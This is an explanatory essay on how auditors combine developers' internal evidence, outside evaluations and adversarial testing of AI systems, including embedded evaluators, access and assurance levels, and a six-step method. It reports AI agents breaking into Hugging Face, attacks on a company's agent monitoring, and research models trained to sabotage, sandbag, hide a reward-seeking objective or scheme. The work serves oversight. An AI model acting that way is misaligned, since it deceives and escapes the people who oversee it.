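# Combining internal, external and adversarial evidence in auditing AI systems

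## The three kinds of evidence and who gathers them

An audit of an AI system is an organised check on whether the developer's statements about that system are true. The developer is the company that builds or runs the system, which includes the AI model, the software and safeguards around it, and the working practices of the people who run it. An auditor can use what the developer's own staff see, what outsiders find when they examine the system, and what testers find when they try to make the system or its safeguards fail. These observers often give different answers, and somebody has to work out what the answers support together. That job became pressing in 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest developers, agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

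### One claim, three observers

A developer might state that "this model does not act outside its authorised scope during internal use." Internal use means the company's own staff run the model, often as an agent, which is a program that carries out a long task by itself with tools such as a web browser or a command line. The authorised scope is the systems, data and actions that the person who set the task has permitted.

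Developers have good reason to care whether such a statement is true. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, alleging that the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, is now assessing a very similar claim at OpenAI: "Models have not attempted subversion during internal use" (quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in his newsletter, thezvi).

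An employee who works with the model every day knows what "authorised scope" means in practice. She knows which passwords an agent normally receives, which warnings her colleagues have learned to ignore, and perhaps which odd episodes were never written up as incidents. She can also search the logs. But she cannot easily be impartial, because she works for the company and may have built the monitoring herself.

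An outside auditor starts with less evidence than insiders have and must ask for more. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic, its nonpublic evidence came from existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. For the claim about scope, an auditor could use the same kinds of material to compare the logs with the incident reports, and could ask each employee separately what happened. She might also ask a question that insiders had no reason to ask, such as whether the monitoring covers every team or only those on the main platform.

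The adversarial tester creates situations in which the model might misbehave. He might set the agent a task that is hard within its permitted scope but easy with a password that someone appears to have left in a file. Or he might attack the safeguard instead of testing the model. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents and had discovered several new vulnerabilities. Such a result weakens the employee's evidence even if she has been entirely honest, because a log without alarms is less reassuring once someone has shown how to avoid triggering them.

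Apollo's wording, "have not attempted", is about the past, so good records could in principle settle whether it is true. The example's "does not act" also covers situations that have not come up yet, for which records are a weak guide and the adversarial tester has more to contribute.

### Claims, evidence, corroboration and discrepancies

In an audit, a claim is a statement about the audited system that is specific enough for evidence to count against it. "Our model is safe" is too vague, because almost any finding is compatible with some reading of it. The claim about scope is specific enough, though an auditor would still want to know what period it covers and who decides what counts as authorised.

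An observation is evidence about a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false, or the reverse. An observation E supports a claim C when P(E | C) is greater than P(E | not C), and a bigger gap means stronger support. Much material that looks reassuring fails this test. If a monitor records only what agents do on one platform, straying elsewhere won't appear in its log, so a clean log is no evidence about what happened elsewhere.

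Corroboration is support for a claim from a second source that could have contradicted the first. An auditor who reads the developer's summary and repeats it has corroborated nothing, however independent she is. In practice, corroboration is hard to distinguish from repetition because outsiders rely heavily on evidence that insiders collect. In its review of a later Anthropic report on the risk that AI systems come to automate AI research, METR noted that the report relied substantially on nonpublic evidence: internal test suites, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how staff used the models. Anthropic had shared some of this with METR in other joint work. An outside conclusion that rests on such material is only partly independent of the developer's own.

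A discrepancy is a difference between two observers' findings on what is meant to be the same claim. Suppose a developer's safety team reports no out-of-scope action in six months. An outside auditor then finds two support tickets in which an agent used somebody else's password, and a tester gets the agent to leave its scope in 3 trials out of 50. The tickets are a discrepancy, unless the safety team meant something narrower by "out of scope". The trials are less clearly a discrepancy, because the tester may have used another configuration (the exact model version, safeguards, tools, prompts and settings of a test) and certainly created temptations that may never have arisen in six months of ordinary work. His result does not show that the team's report is wrong, but it gives the team a reason to search the six months again for the behaviour he provoked.

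### Who the observer works for, and how the observer works

Internal, external and adversarial evidence can overlap, because the first two are defined by who employs the observer and the third by how the observer works. An adversarial observer tries to cause a failure instead of reading records or running standard tests.

These kinds of evidence overlap. Most large developers have a red team that attacks the company's own product, and its findings are both internal and adversarial. For Anthropic, METR has reviewed risk reports through documents and interviews, which is external work, and has attacked the monitoring system, which is both external and adversarial. Governments also do adversarial work. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, attacked the company's ChatGPT Agent product and found two security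 vulnerabilities that OpenAI had not known about. The government team at first believed that nobody could exploit them but changed its mind after further work, so the same adversarial tester can reach different conclusions at different times.

The distinction is useful when someone describes an audit as "independent" or "rigorous". Independence depends on who employs the auditor, and a fully independent auditor may never have tried to make the system fail. A developer's red team may try very hard to do so and still report to a manager who wants to release the product soon.

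### Why combine them

The three kinds of evidence are worth combining because each has different weaknesses. Developers know their systems best, and NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a US government agency's report on AI accountability, found internal evaluation more mature than external. The agency also warned that companies may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would. Outsiders, however, are often short of time. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, got four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release, instead of the agreed five. A voluntary standard for evaluators says 20 or more are often needed. Adversarial testers can find problems that the other two groups would not think to look for, but they work in artificial conditions. Alex Mallen of Redwood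 Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to know whether test results are informative outside the test setting. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test.

Combining the three kinds of evidence is worthwhile because their weaknesses have different causes. A manager's leniency does not alter the transcript of an outsider's attack, and an artificial test set-up does not alter last year's logs. If all three kinds support the same conclusion, no single one of these flaws can explain the result. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives a similar reason for using outsiders, saying that they add evidence to the company's own safety claims and protect against blind spots. The argument is weaker when the observers are not independent, for instance when they all rely on one monitoring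 system with a gap in it.

Social scientists worked through this problem decades earlier. In *The Research Act* (1970), the sociologist Norman Denzin argued that researchers should study the same thing in several ways so that the bias of one approach does not decide the result. He called this triangulation, after the surveyor's practice of fixing a point by taking bearings on it from two others, and distinguished four forms: using several data sources, investigators, theories or methods. Adding an outside auditor to an internal team is triangulation by investigator, and adding an attack to a review of records is triangulation by method. However, auditors can be less sure than surveyors that their separate observations concern the same thing.

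### Who is evaluating whom in late 2026

Until recently most outside evaluators tested a model only briefly, before its release. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the developer with some of the access an employee has. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Within a week more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Two of their requests concern combining evidence. They asked each company to embed several evaluation organisations, and to encourage them to share how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of the company's employees.

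Anthropic moved first, and *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that it agreed to pay the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team employee-like access, with the stated aim of closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

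Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers that Anthropic is building for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to limited redactions. Those in the third also get employee-like access, and Infobae reports that only METR has reached this tier.

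OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements with four organisations. The table's Anthropic rows are based on Reuters, and its OpenAI rows are based on the announcements that thezvi reproduces.

| Developer | Evaluator | Subject of the work | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | Third tier; six staff |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | First tier |
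| Anthropic | Accenture, through its AI business Faculty | Model evaluations, adversarial testing, whether models behave as intended | Early stage |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against the developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months |
| OpenAI | METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | First phase; a second assessment, of monitoring, still under discussion |
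| OpenAI | Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Six weeks; a longer follow-on intended for early 2027 |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

(Reinforcement learning is training by reward. Alignment is the degree to which a model does what its developers intend.)

Apollo's assignment comes closest to combining all three kinds of evidence. Besides the claim about internal use, Apollo will assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert control, whether strong evaluations and red teaming elicit subversion, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. This work requires internal records and adversarial tests, and Apollo will judge both as an outsider. Unusually, Transluce will examine the developer's tests rather than its models.

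Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. He also says that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. If he is right, the public will have mostly internal evidence from OpenAI on that question. At Anthropic, METR's remit includes the company's practices.

### What the accord and the law require

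On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers: technical controls, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing, and an independent board committee that receives reports from both. The signatories have therefore promised internal and external evidence on the same question, and a committee that must read the two side by side. They have not agreed on a common auditor or testing method, so each company must settle with its auditor how much of the work will be adversarial.

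In December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to aim for a first meeting of the board committees by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

The federal government has its own voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models, which supports a June 2 executive order. In a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a group of advocates asked the president to release the framework's text. Without it, outsiders could not tell what evidence the federal reviewers would collect.

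Legal requirements for third-party evaluation are rarer. Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits of developers of the most advanced models, which NPR overlooked when it reported, soon after the companies signed the accord, that no law yet mandated third-party evaluation. California's SB 53, from 2025, only requires large developers to disclose how far third-party evaluators took part in assessing a new model, and they can report that none did. California adopted further acts bearing on outside assessment in September 2026.

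The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to conduct and document adversarial testing, but their own staff may do it. Companies can also voluntarily sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models that pose systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched and found nobody suitable. The code calls for "appropriate" access for these evaluators but does not specify what that means in practice.

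The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress from one Democratic and one Republican representative, would embed outside evaluators in the companies that build the most advanced models. OpenAI supports the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Bogen, the chief technologist of the Center for Democracy & Technology, doubts that testing is enough without other tools to change what companies do. As of late November, the bill had not become law, and it was still undecided who would license the auditors and who would pay them.

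## What insiders, outside auditors and adversarial testers can each see

### Insiders

A developer's employees work closest to the audited system, but an auditor should not treat them as a single source. The engineers who build the system, the risk team that tests it and the internal auditors who check on both groups know different things and have different reasons to keep quiet.

The builders have the training records and the informal knowledge that comes from working with the system every day. They know which data went into the model, which experiments failed and which version went to customers. Outside their own project, they depend on what colleagues tell them. Where a developer splits sensitive work into compartments, the people who trained a model may never see the incident reports about it. Builders also get used to their system's oddities, and someone who has dismissed the same false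 alarm forty times will probably dismiss a real one too. Engineers also have little career incentive to report a serious flaw, since doing so may delay a release that their colleagues have worked on for months.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by more than 40 researchers for outside audits of the most advanced developers, describes two pressures of this kind. One is groupthink, in which members of a close-knit team keep their doubts to themselves and explain warnings away together. The other is commercial pressure on safety teams to test less, or to approve a model early, so that the company can meet its release date.

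The risk team tests models before release and investigates incidents. It has less of its own work to defend than the builders. But it needs the builders to explain the training, and it often answers to the same executives. Its big advantage over outsiders is that it can test a model on the company's real work.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, used this advantage to test Anthropic's own pre-release audit. They used records of how staff worked with the company's models to train three versions of a model to sabotage Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code. They added two harmless versions. An automated auditing agent put all five through about 700 test scenarios. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to work out which models were the saboteurs.

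Bowman classified all five models correctly, but the agent alone identified only one saboteur. Its transcripts contained clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but it lost them by summarising and averaging thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. Bowman found them by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. The result is encouraging only for models that don't try to hide their misbehaviour, since the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to conceal anything. It is also less encouraging for outsiders, because the saboteurs misbehaved mostly on tasks like Anthropic's own. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that an auditor without such tasks would struggle to tell the saboteurs from the harmless models.

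### Internal audit functions

An internal audit function is a group that checks whether a company's controls work and reports to the board instead of to the managers whose work it checks. Listed companies and banks usually have one. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes what such a group might do at an AI developer. In principle, it could see any internal information. It could audit the model, for example by checking whether the tests for dangerous capabilities reflect how the model really behaves. It could also audit the systems around the model, such as whether the monitoring records what it should, or the governance, such as who can approve a release and who can overrule them. Findings about the model are the most direct evidence of danger, but they go out of date fastest because models and attack methods change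 quickly. Findings about governance last longest and cost the least to produce.

Internal auditors will see less than their formal rights suggest. AI specialists are scarce, so an auditor may have to ask the people who built the system what a log means. The auditor is also a company employee, and Gomez and colleagues cite an earlier warning by the researcher Jonas Schuett that independence is hard to preserve in a fast-moving firm run by its founder. They see advantages in having a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists.

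In December 2025 they found little evidence that anyone was checking AI developers' company-wide controls in this way. The EU code of practice requires its signatories to make someone responsible for assessing how they manage systemic risk, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. The signatories of the White House accord have since promised a similar arrangement, with an internal team that reports to a board committee.

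### Outside auditors

An outside auditor directly observes only what she tests or inspects herself. She learns almost everything about the past from employees or from records they selected. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) mentions that OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results. An auditor can report such an assurance but cannot check it without seeing the company's results.

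An outside auditor can be blunter than an employee because her career does not depend on the release. If she works with several developers, she can also notice when one lacks a safeguard the others have. Competitors can act as outside auditors too. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own tests on each other's public models, and Anthropic reported learning about limitations in its own models from OpenAI's results. A competitor has technical knowledge that many auditors lack, but it also has an interest in the result.

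Outsiders are most likely to miss things they don't know exist. Brundage and colleagues call one version of this "portfolio blindness". A developer has many models at once, including test versions and internal tools with more permissions than the public product. An auditor may correctly conclude that the main product is well controlled while nobody examines a riskier model that only staff use. Her conclusion can also quickly become outdated if the developer gives the audited model a new tool or loosens a filter.

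Outside evaluators' independence is limited because they depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money, so a harsh report may lose them the next assignment. They can also be short of time. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, whereas the EU code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones, so they tend to find only the obvious problems.

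### Adversarial testers

An adversarial tester can prove that a failure exists, whereas reading records seldom gives such a clear answer. If a developer claims that nobody can get instructions for making a nerve agent past its filter, one repeatable attack that succeeds refutes the claim, and the developer can run the same attack to confirm the result.

He cannot say how often the failure happens in normal use. For a failure that needs a particular kind of situation, the rate per task is

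P(failure) = P(situation arises) × P(failure | situation arises)

An adversarial tester creates the situation being tested, so he learns only how often the system fails once it has arisen. Suppose an agent leaves its authorised scope in 3 of 50 trials, or 6%. If a similar situation arises in one of every 10,000 ordinary tasks, the company should expect about six failures per million tasks. If it arises in one of every ten, the figure is 6,000. Only someone with usage records can tell which is closer. Treutlein and colleagues similarly say that the scores from their own audit can be used to compare models that faced the same scenarios, but that the absolute numbers mean little because they depend on which scenarios the testers chose.

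An adversarial tester cannot show that no failure remains. If an attack fails in all 300 attempts, the tester can be 95% confident that it works less than about 1% of the time, because an attack with a 1% success rate would fail 300 times in a row only about 5% of the time. This bound applies only to the attack tested.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) show that the choice of tests affects which hidden behaviours an auditor finds. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an AI agent investigate them. Some investigations gave the agent transcripts from Petri, an automated tester whose standard scenarios mostly offer a model the chance to commit serious sabotage. With these transcripts, the agent identified models that defer too much to users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17 when it could only chat with the models. But it identified a hidden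 behaviour concerning animal welfare in 37 attempts, down from 60, and its overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%.

Testers have biases of their own. A freelancer paid for each vulnerability gets nothing for a null result, so he may present a contrived failure as a serious one. An employee who attacks his own company's product may be tempted to stop while the results still look good. Testers who see only the final answers also often cannot tell whether an attack failed because the model refused or because a separate filter blocked its reply. The difference matters a great deal if some customers get the model without the filter.

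### What each step of access adds

How much outsiders and testers can find depends on what the developer lets them do. In early 2024, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading models mainly sent the model requests and examined its replies. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued that this was not enough. A language model accepts so many inputs that auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they easily miss backdoors, which are hidden triggers for bad behaviour. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to answer those well without fixing the underlying flaw.

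*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) values queries more highly because they give concrete evidence about the actual system, but it also treats them as a minimum. By January 2026, the discussion had shifted to what else auditors should get. Charnock and colleagues treated access to the model, information about it and time as separate, and defined three access levels, AL1 to AL3, for tests of dangerous capabilities.

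An auditor can use ordinary queries to learn how the product responds, but if it refuses, she cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or has only learned to decline. Under AL1 she therefore also gets a version without safety training and can switch off the filters. She can read the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers, which helps her distinguish inability from poor effort. She also receives the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model) and information about the safeguards, but she has to take the developer's word for its internal test results.

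AL2 adds fine-tuning, further training on examples the auditor chooses. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities a model has but does not normally show, so it gives a better estimate of the worst case. The auditor can also see the probabilities the model assigns to possible words, which makes it easier to estimate how often it would give a rare answer. The developer describes its own evaluation methods in detail, but the auditor still has to trust that the developer followed them. Charnock and colleagues call this kind of fine-tuning "grey-box" access, while Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as "white-box", so two audits with the same label may have involved different access.

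At AL3, the auditor can read and alter the activations, the numbers inside the model as it processes text, and use them to look for signs of deception or to design stronger attacks. She also gets a detailed breakdown of the training data and full transcripts of internal tests, though she must still trust that these records are complete. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on closed commercial models. OpenAI agreed in November to have Goodfire study the workings of OpenAI's models during training, which is a step toward such access.

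The last step is access to documents and staff. Even with full access to a model, an auditor cannot learn from it who approved its release or whether anyone read the alarms. She needs decision records, incident reports and interviews for that, which is largely why the employee-like access METR now has at Anthropic is useful. Charnock and colleagues argue that these kinds of access cannot replace one another. An auditor who has the full training data but can only send queries to the model will still find it very hard to detect a backdoor.

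### AI Assurance Levels

Access levels describe only what an auditor received. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how far a reader should rely on her conclusion. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Duration and cost | What the auditor does | What she still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Tests one system through queries, reads selected documents, interviews key staff | Most of what the developer says, including that staff do what the documents describe |
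| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more; $1 million or more | Repeats a sample of internal tests, reads logs and decision records, checks that the tested model is the one in use | That the parts she sampled are typical and nobody is actively deceiving her |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Examines any system or decision, with full access to internals and continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one of the auditors is honest and competent |
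| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Verifies hardware and tamper-evident logs, inspects without warning, uses several independent teams | That nobody has found a completely new way to evade checks or break well-studied cryptography |

An auditor at AAL-1 or AAL-2 can catch mistakes and carelessness but will probably miss deliberate fraud. A high assurance level doesn't mean the findings are favorable, since an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

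Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. At the time, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. By their definitions, Transluce's six-week assignment at OpenAI is too short for AAL-2. Apollo's four months there might be long enough if Apollo sees the records and can interview staff across the company.

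### The auditing game of 2025

Real audits are a poor way to learn which kinds of access help, because nobody knows what the auditors missed. In an auditing game, one group trains a model with a known flaw and other groups try to find it without being told what it is.

Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes the game that later researchers built on. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that scores its answers and sometimes makes systematic errors. Marks and colleagues taught their model about a set of these errors through specially written documents, then trained it to exploit some of them. It then exploited others that the training had never rewarded. It had acquired a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even where users would not want it. For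 example, it recommended bottled water too often. The researchers also trained it to keep the objective secret.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three had the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and its training data, much as a developer's own risk team would. The fourth could only send queries, like most outside auditors at the time, and did not find the hidden objective. The other three all found it. They searched the training data, provoked revealing answers with unusual prompts, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity down into recognisable concepts.

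The game gives only limited support to Casper and colleagues, because just four teams played. The fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, so the game cannot show which mattered more, and its members may simply have been less skilled or less lucky. People also cannot replay the game once they know the answer, so Anthropic had AI agents play it many times, as *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes. An agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools won 13% of the time, and 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many agents. Tools for reading the model's internals and for searching the training data were key to winning. However, the researchers had used the same game to develop the agents, so the result may not carry over to other models.

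There is some evidence that access to a model's internals does not always help an audit. On Sheshadri and colleagues' 56 models, the AI agent did best with tools that required no such access. The most effective method used a second model to write many varied passages for the audited model to continue, and raised the success rate from 35.5% to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered internals helped somewhat on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but made almost no difference on comparable models that had learned from examples. The model in the 2025 game learned partly from documents, which may be why internals were so useful there.

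Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools which produced good evidence on their own often failed to help the agent, because it used them too little or could not interpret their output. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, where agents had to predict how a model would respond to edited prompts. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that just read the transcript. Human specialists might get more out of the same tools, but giving an auditor access to internals helps little if the auditor cannot use it.

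Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether auditors also accuse harmless models of sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. The UK AI Security Institute led the whole project. One team trained two sandbagging models and three harmless ones, and could give any of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors. The auditors spent up to 160 person-hours on transcripts, prompts and probes of the models' internals. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three harmless models.

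The auditors then received another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They caught the sandbagger they had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the full ability of both sandbaggers, so fine-tuning helps auditors find out what a model can do. It is less useful for proving that a model was sandbagging, because the same training sometimes improved the harmless models too. Taylor and colleagues caution that full ability may be easier to restore in deliberately trained sandbaggers like theirs than in a model that underperforms without being deliberately trained to.

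### Which observer can check which claim

The table below applies to an outside auditor who has documents, interviews and access to the model. Many auditors still do not have all three.

| Type of claim | Builders and risk team | Internal audit | Outside auditor | Adversarial tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The model cannot do X" | Can test every version at length, but may stop trying too early | Can check that staff ran the tests properly | Can test independently, given time and a version without safeguards | One success refutes the claim; failed attempts support it weakly |
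| "The model has not done X" | Have the logs and remember unrecorded episodes, but may have dismissed some | Can search any log and check what it covers | Sees the records she receives and can question staff separately | Can show that the monitoring would have missed X |
| "The model has no hidden objective" | Have the training data and internals, but may not think to look | Needs specialists | Weak with queries alone; training data and internals can help | Can provoke revealing behaviour, unless the model recognises the test |
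| "Our safeguard blocks X" | Know the design and its known gaps | Can check that the safeguard is running in practice | Can compare it with other developers' safeguards | Best placed |
| "X is rare in normal use" | Best placed, because they have the usage records | Can check how staff counted | Depends on the sample of records she receives | Can estimate how often X follows a given situation, but not how often the situation arises |
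| "Staff follow our safety procedures" | Know what really happens, but are reporting on themselves | Best placed inside the company | Can compare decision records with interviews | Can stage an incident and see who responds |
| "We have no undisclosed high-risk model" | May not know about other compartments | Has the right to look everywhere | Hard to check without full records of computer use | Little to contribute |

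## Turning a safety claim into tests for each observer

Few important claims fit in a single row of that table. If three observers each check the claim that "this model does not act outside its authorised scope during internal use", they will probably answer three different questions. The six steps below turn such a claim into tests whose results the observers can compare.

### Step 1: Split the claim into parts that can fail separately

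The claim about scope rests on at least four statements:

- Agents have stayed within scope in ordinary work.
- They would also stay within it when the permitted route is hard and a forbidden one is easy.
- The monitoring records any departure.
- Staff read the alarms and act on them.

Any one of these could be false while the others are true. If the team does not separate them, it tends to treat good evidence for one as evidence for the rest. For example, a good result on a test that tempts the system to misbehave can lead the team to overlook that nobody reads the alarms.

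Safety engineers organise such parts into a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope in which the case holds. A developer's safety case is a convenient source of parts to test, but an auditor should also look for parts its writers left out, because they are arguing for a conclusion.

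### Step 2: Write down what would refute each part

Before testing, the team writes down, for each part of the claim, a finding that would make it reject that part. One confirmed case of an agent using a password it was not given would refute the part about ordinary work. For behaviour under temptation, the team might choose a rate, such as more than one departure in 100 trials.

Without this step, a developer can describe almost any result as reassuring. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* says that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published the results of tests for dangerous capabilities but usually did not explain why those results, which often seemed strong, indicated safety. Comparisons between models have a similar weakness. Anthropic says in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means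 the model scored better on tests that somebody built.

The team also needs to know that its test could produce the finding that would refute the claim. Barnett and Thiergart argued in *Declare and Justify* (2024) that regulators should require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, such as that the developers have considered every serious threat, that the test tasks are a valid substitute for the real danger, and that the testers have brought out what the model can do. They thought that developers could not yet justify many of these assumptions well. An audit team can check some of its own assumptions by experiment, for example by having an agent deliberately take a marked password and seeing whether the log records it.

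### Step 3: Assign two sources that could each produce the refuting finding

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, gives three reasons for bringing in third parties: they can help confirm safety claims, add independence of method and supplement the developer's expertise. A second source serves the first two purposes only if it could find the problem on its own. A monitoring log, an incident database and a weekly safety summary are effectively one source if staff open an incident only when the monitor raises an alarm. The team should therefore trace where each source gets its information.

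A plan for the claim about scope might look like this:

| Part of the claim | Refuting finding | One source | Another source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents have stayed in scope | One confirmed use of a password nobody gave the agent | Internal audit searches the login records of the systems agents can reach | Outside auditor reads support tickets and interviews staff |
| Agents would resist temptation | More than 1 departure in 100 trials | Developer's red team, using real company tasks | Outside tester, using his own scenarios |
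| Monitoring records departures | A staged departure that raises no alarm | Outside tester acts in an agent's place | Internal audit stages departures on each platform |
| Staff act on alarms | A serious alarm that nobody opens within a day | Internal audit compares the times of alarms and responses | Outside auditor arranges a false alarm and watches |

OpenAI and Apollo Research studied training meant to reduce scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. According to AI News' *OpenAI and Apollo Research tackle AI scheming with new evaluations*, different researchers built the test environments independently, and scheming dropped significantly across 26 evaluations. In a later test on a dataset OpenAI had made to resemble real conversations, deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. The two sets of results are not directly comparable because the methods differ,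 but a good deal of deception remained in the conversations closer to ordinary use.

### Step 4: Fix the configuration and record it

For every test, the team should record:

- the exact model version, or the checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training);
- the system prompt, tools and permissions;
- the filters and monitors in operation, with their versions;
- the settings, including how long the model may reason and how many attempts it gets;
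- the elicitation effort, such as hours spent, prompts tried and any fine-tuning;
- the method of scoring and who or what applied it;
- the dates, and any change the developer made during the test.

Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that moving from a single model to a whole system, and then to several agents, adds many more sources of variance. If an outside tester gets 3 departures in 50 trials and the developer's team gets none, nobody can tell without a record of what each one tested whether they disagree about the same system or tested different ones. By the time someone asks, the developer may have withdrawn the version that failed.

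The team cannot fix the configuration for past use, since staff will have worked with several versions over six months. The auditor therefore has to match each log entry to the version running at the time. Fixing the configuration also leaves others untested, so once the observers have finished the comparable tests, the adversarial tester should be free to vary it, provided he records each change.

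### Step 5: Record findings before seeing anyone else's

Each observer writes down what she found, how sure she is and what she could not check, then gives a dated copy to someone who is not testing. The observers exchange results only after everyone has done this.

An auditor who knows that the safety team found nothing may read an ambiguous transcript more charitably or stop looking sooner. If observers share drafts from the start, their conclusions can converge without anyone being dishonest, and nobody can later tell what each observer would have concluded alone. Embedded evaluators will find it especially hard to form their conclusions independently, because they work beside the people whose findings they are checking.

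### Step 6: Agree what size of difference triggers an inquiry

Suppose the developer's red team records 2 departures in 200 trials and an outside tester records 3 in 50, with the same configuration and scenarios. Their rates are 1% and 6%. If the true rate is the same in both tests, the probability that at least three of the five departures fall in the smaller test by chance is

P = Σ C(50, k) × C(200, 5 − k) / C(250, 5), for k = 3, 4, 5

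where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k trials from n. The result is about 5.6%. A developer who wants to move on can call the difference chance, while an auditor who wants to investigate can point out that one rate is six times the other. If they have not agreed on a rule beforehand, the argument will probably go to whoever has more power.

They might agree to investigate any difference that chance would produce less than 10% of the time. This rule would trigger an inquiry here. It would also cause up to about two needless inquiries, on average, for every 20 comparisons in which the true rates are the same. For grave failures, the team should investigate even a single case that one observer finds and another does not, such as an agent deleting its own logs.

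### Sharing leads or working blind

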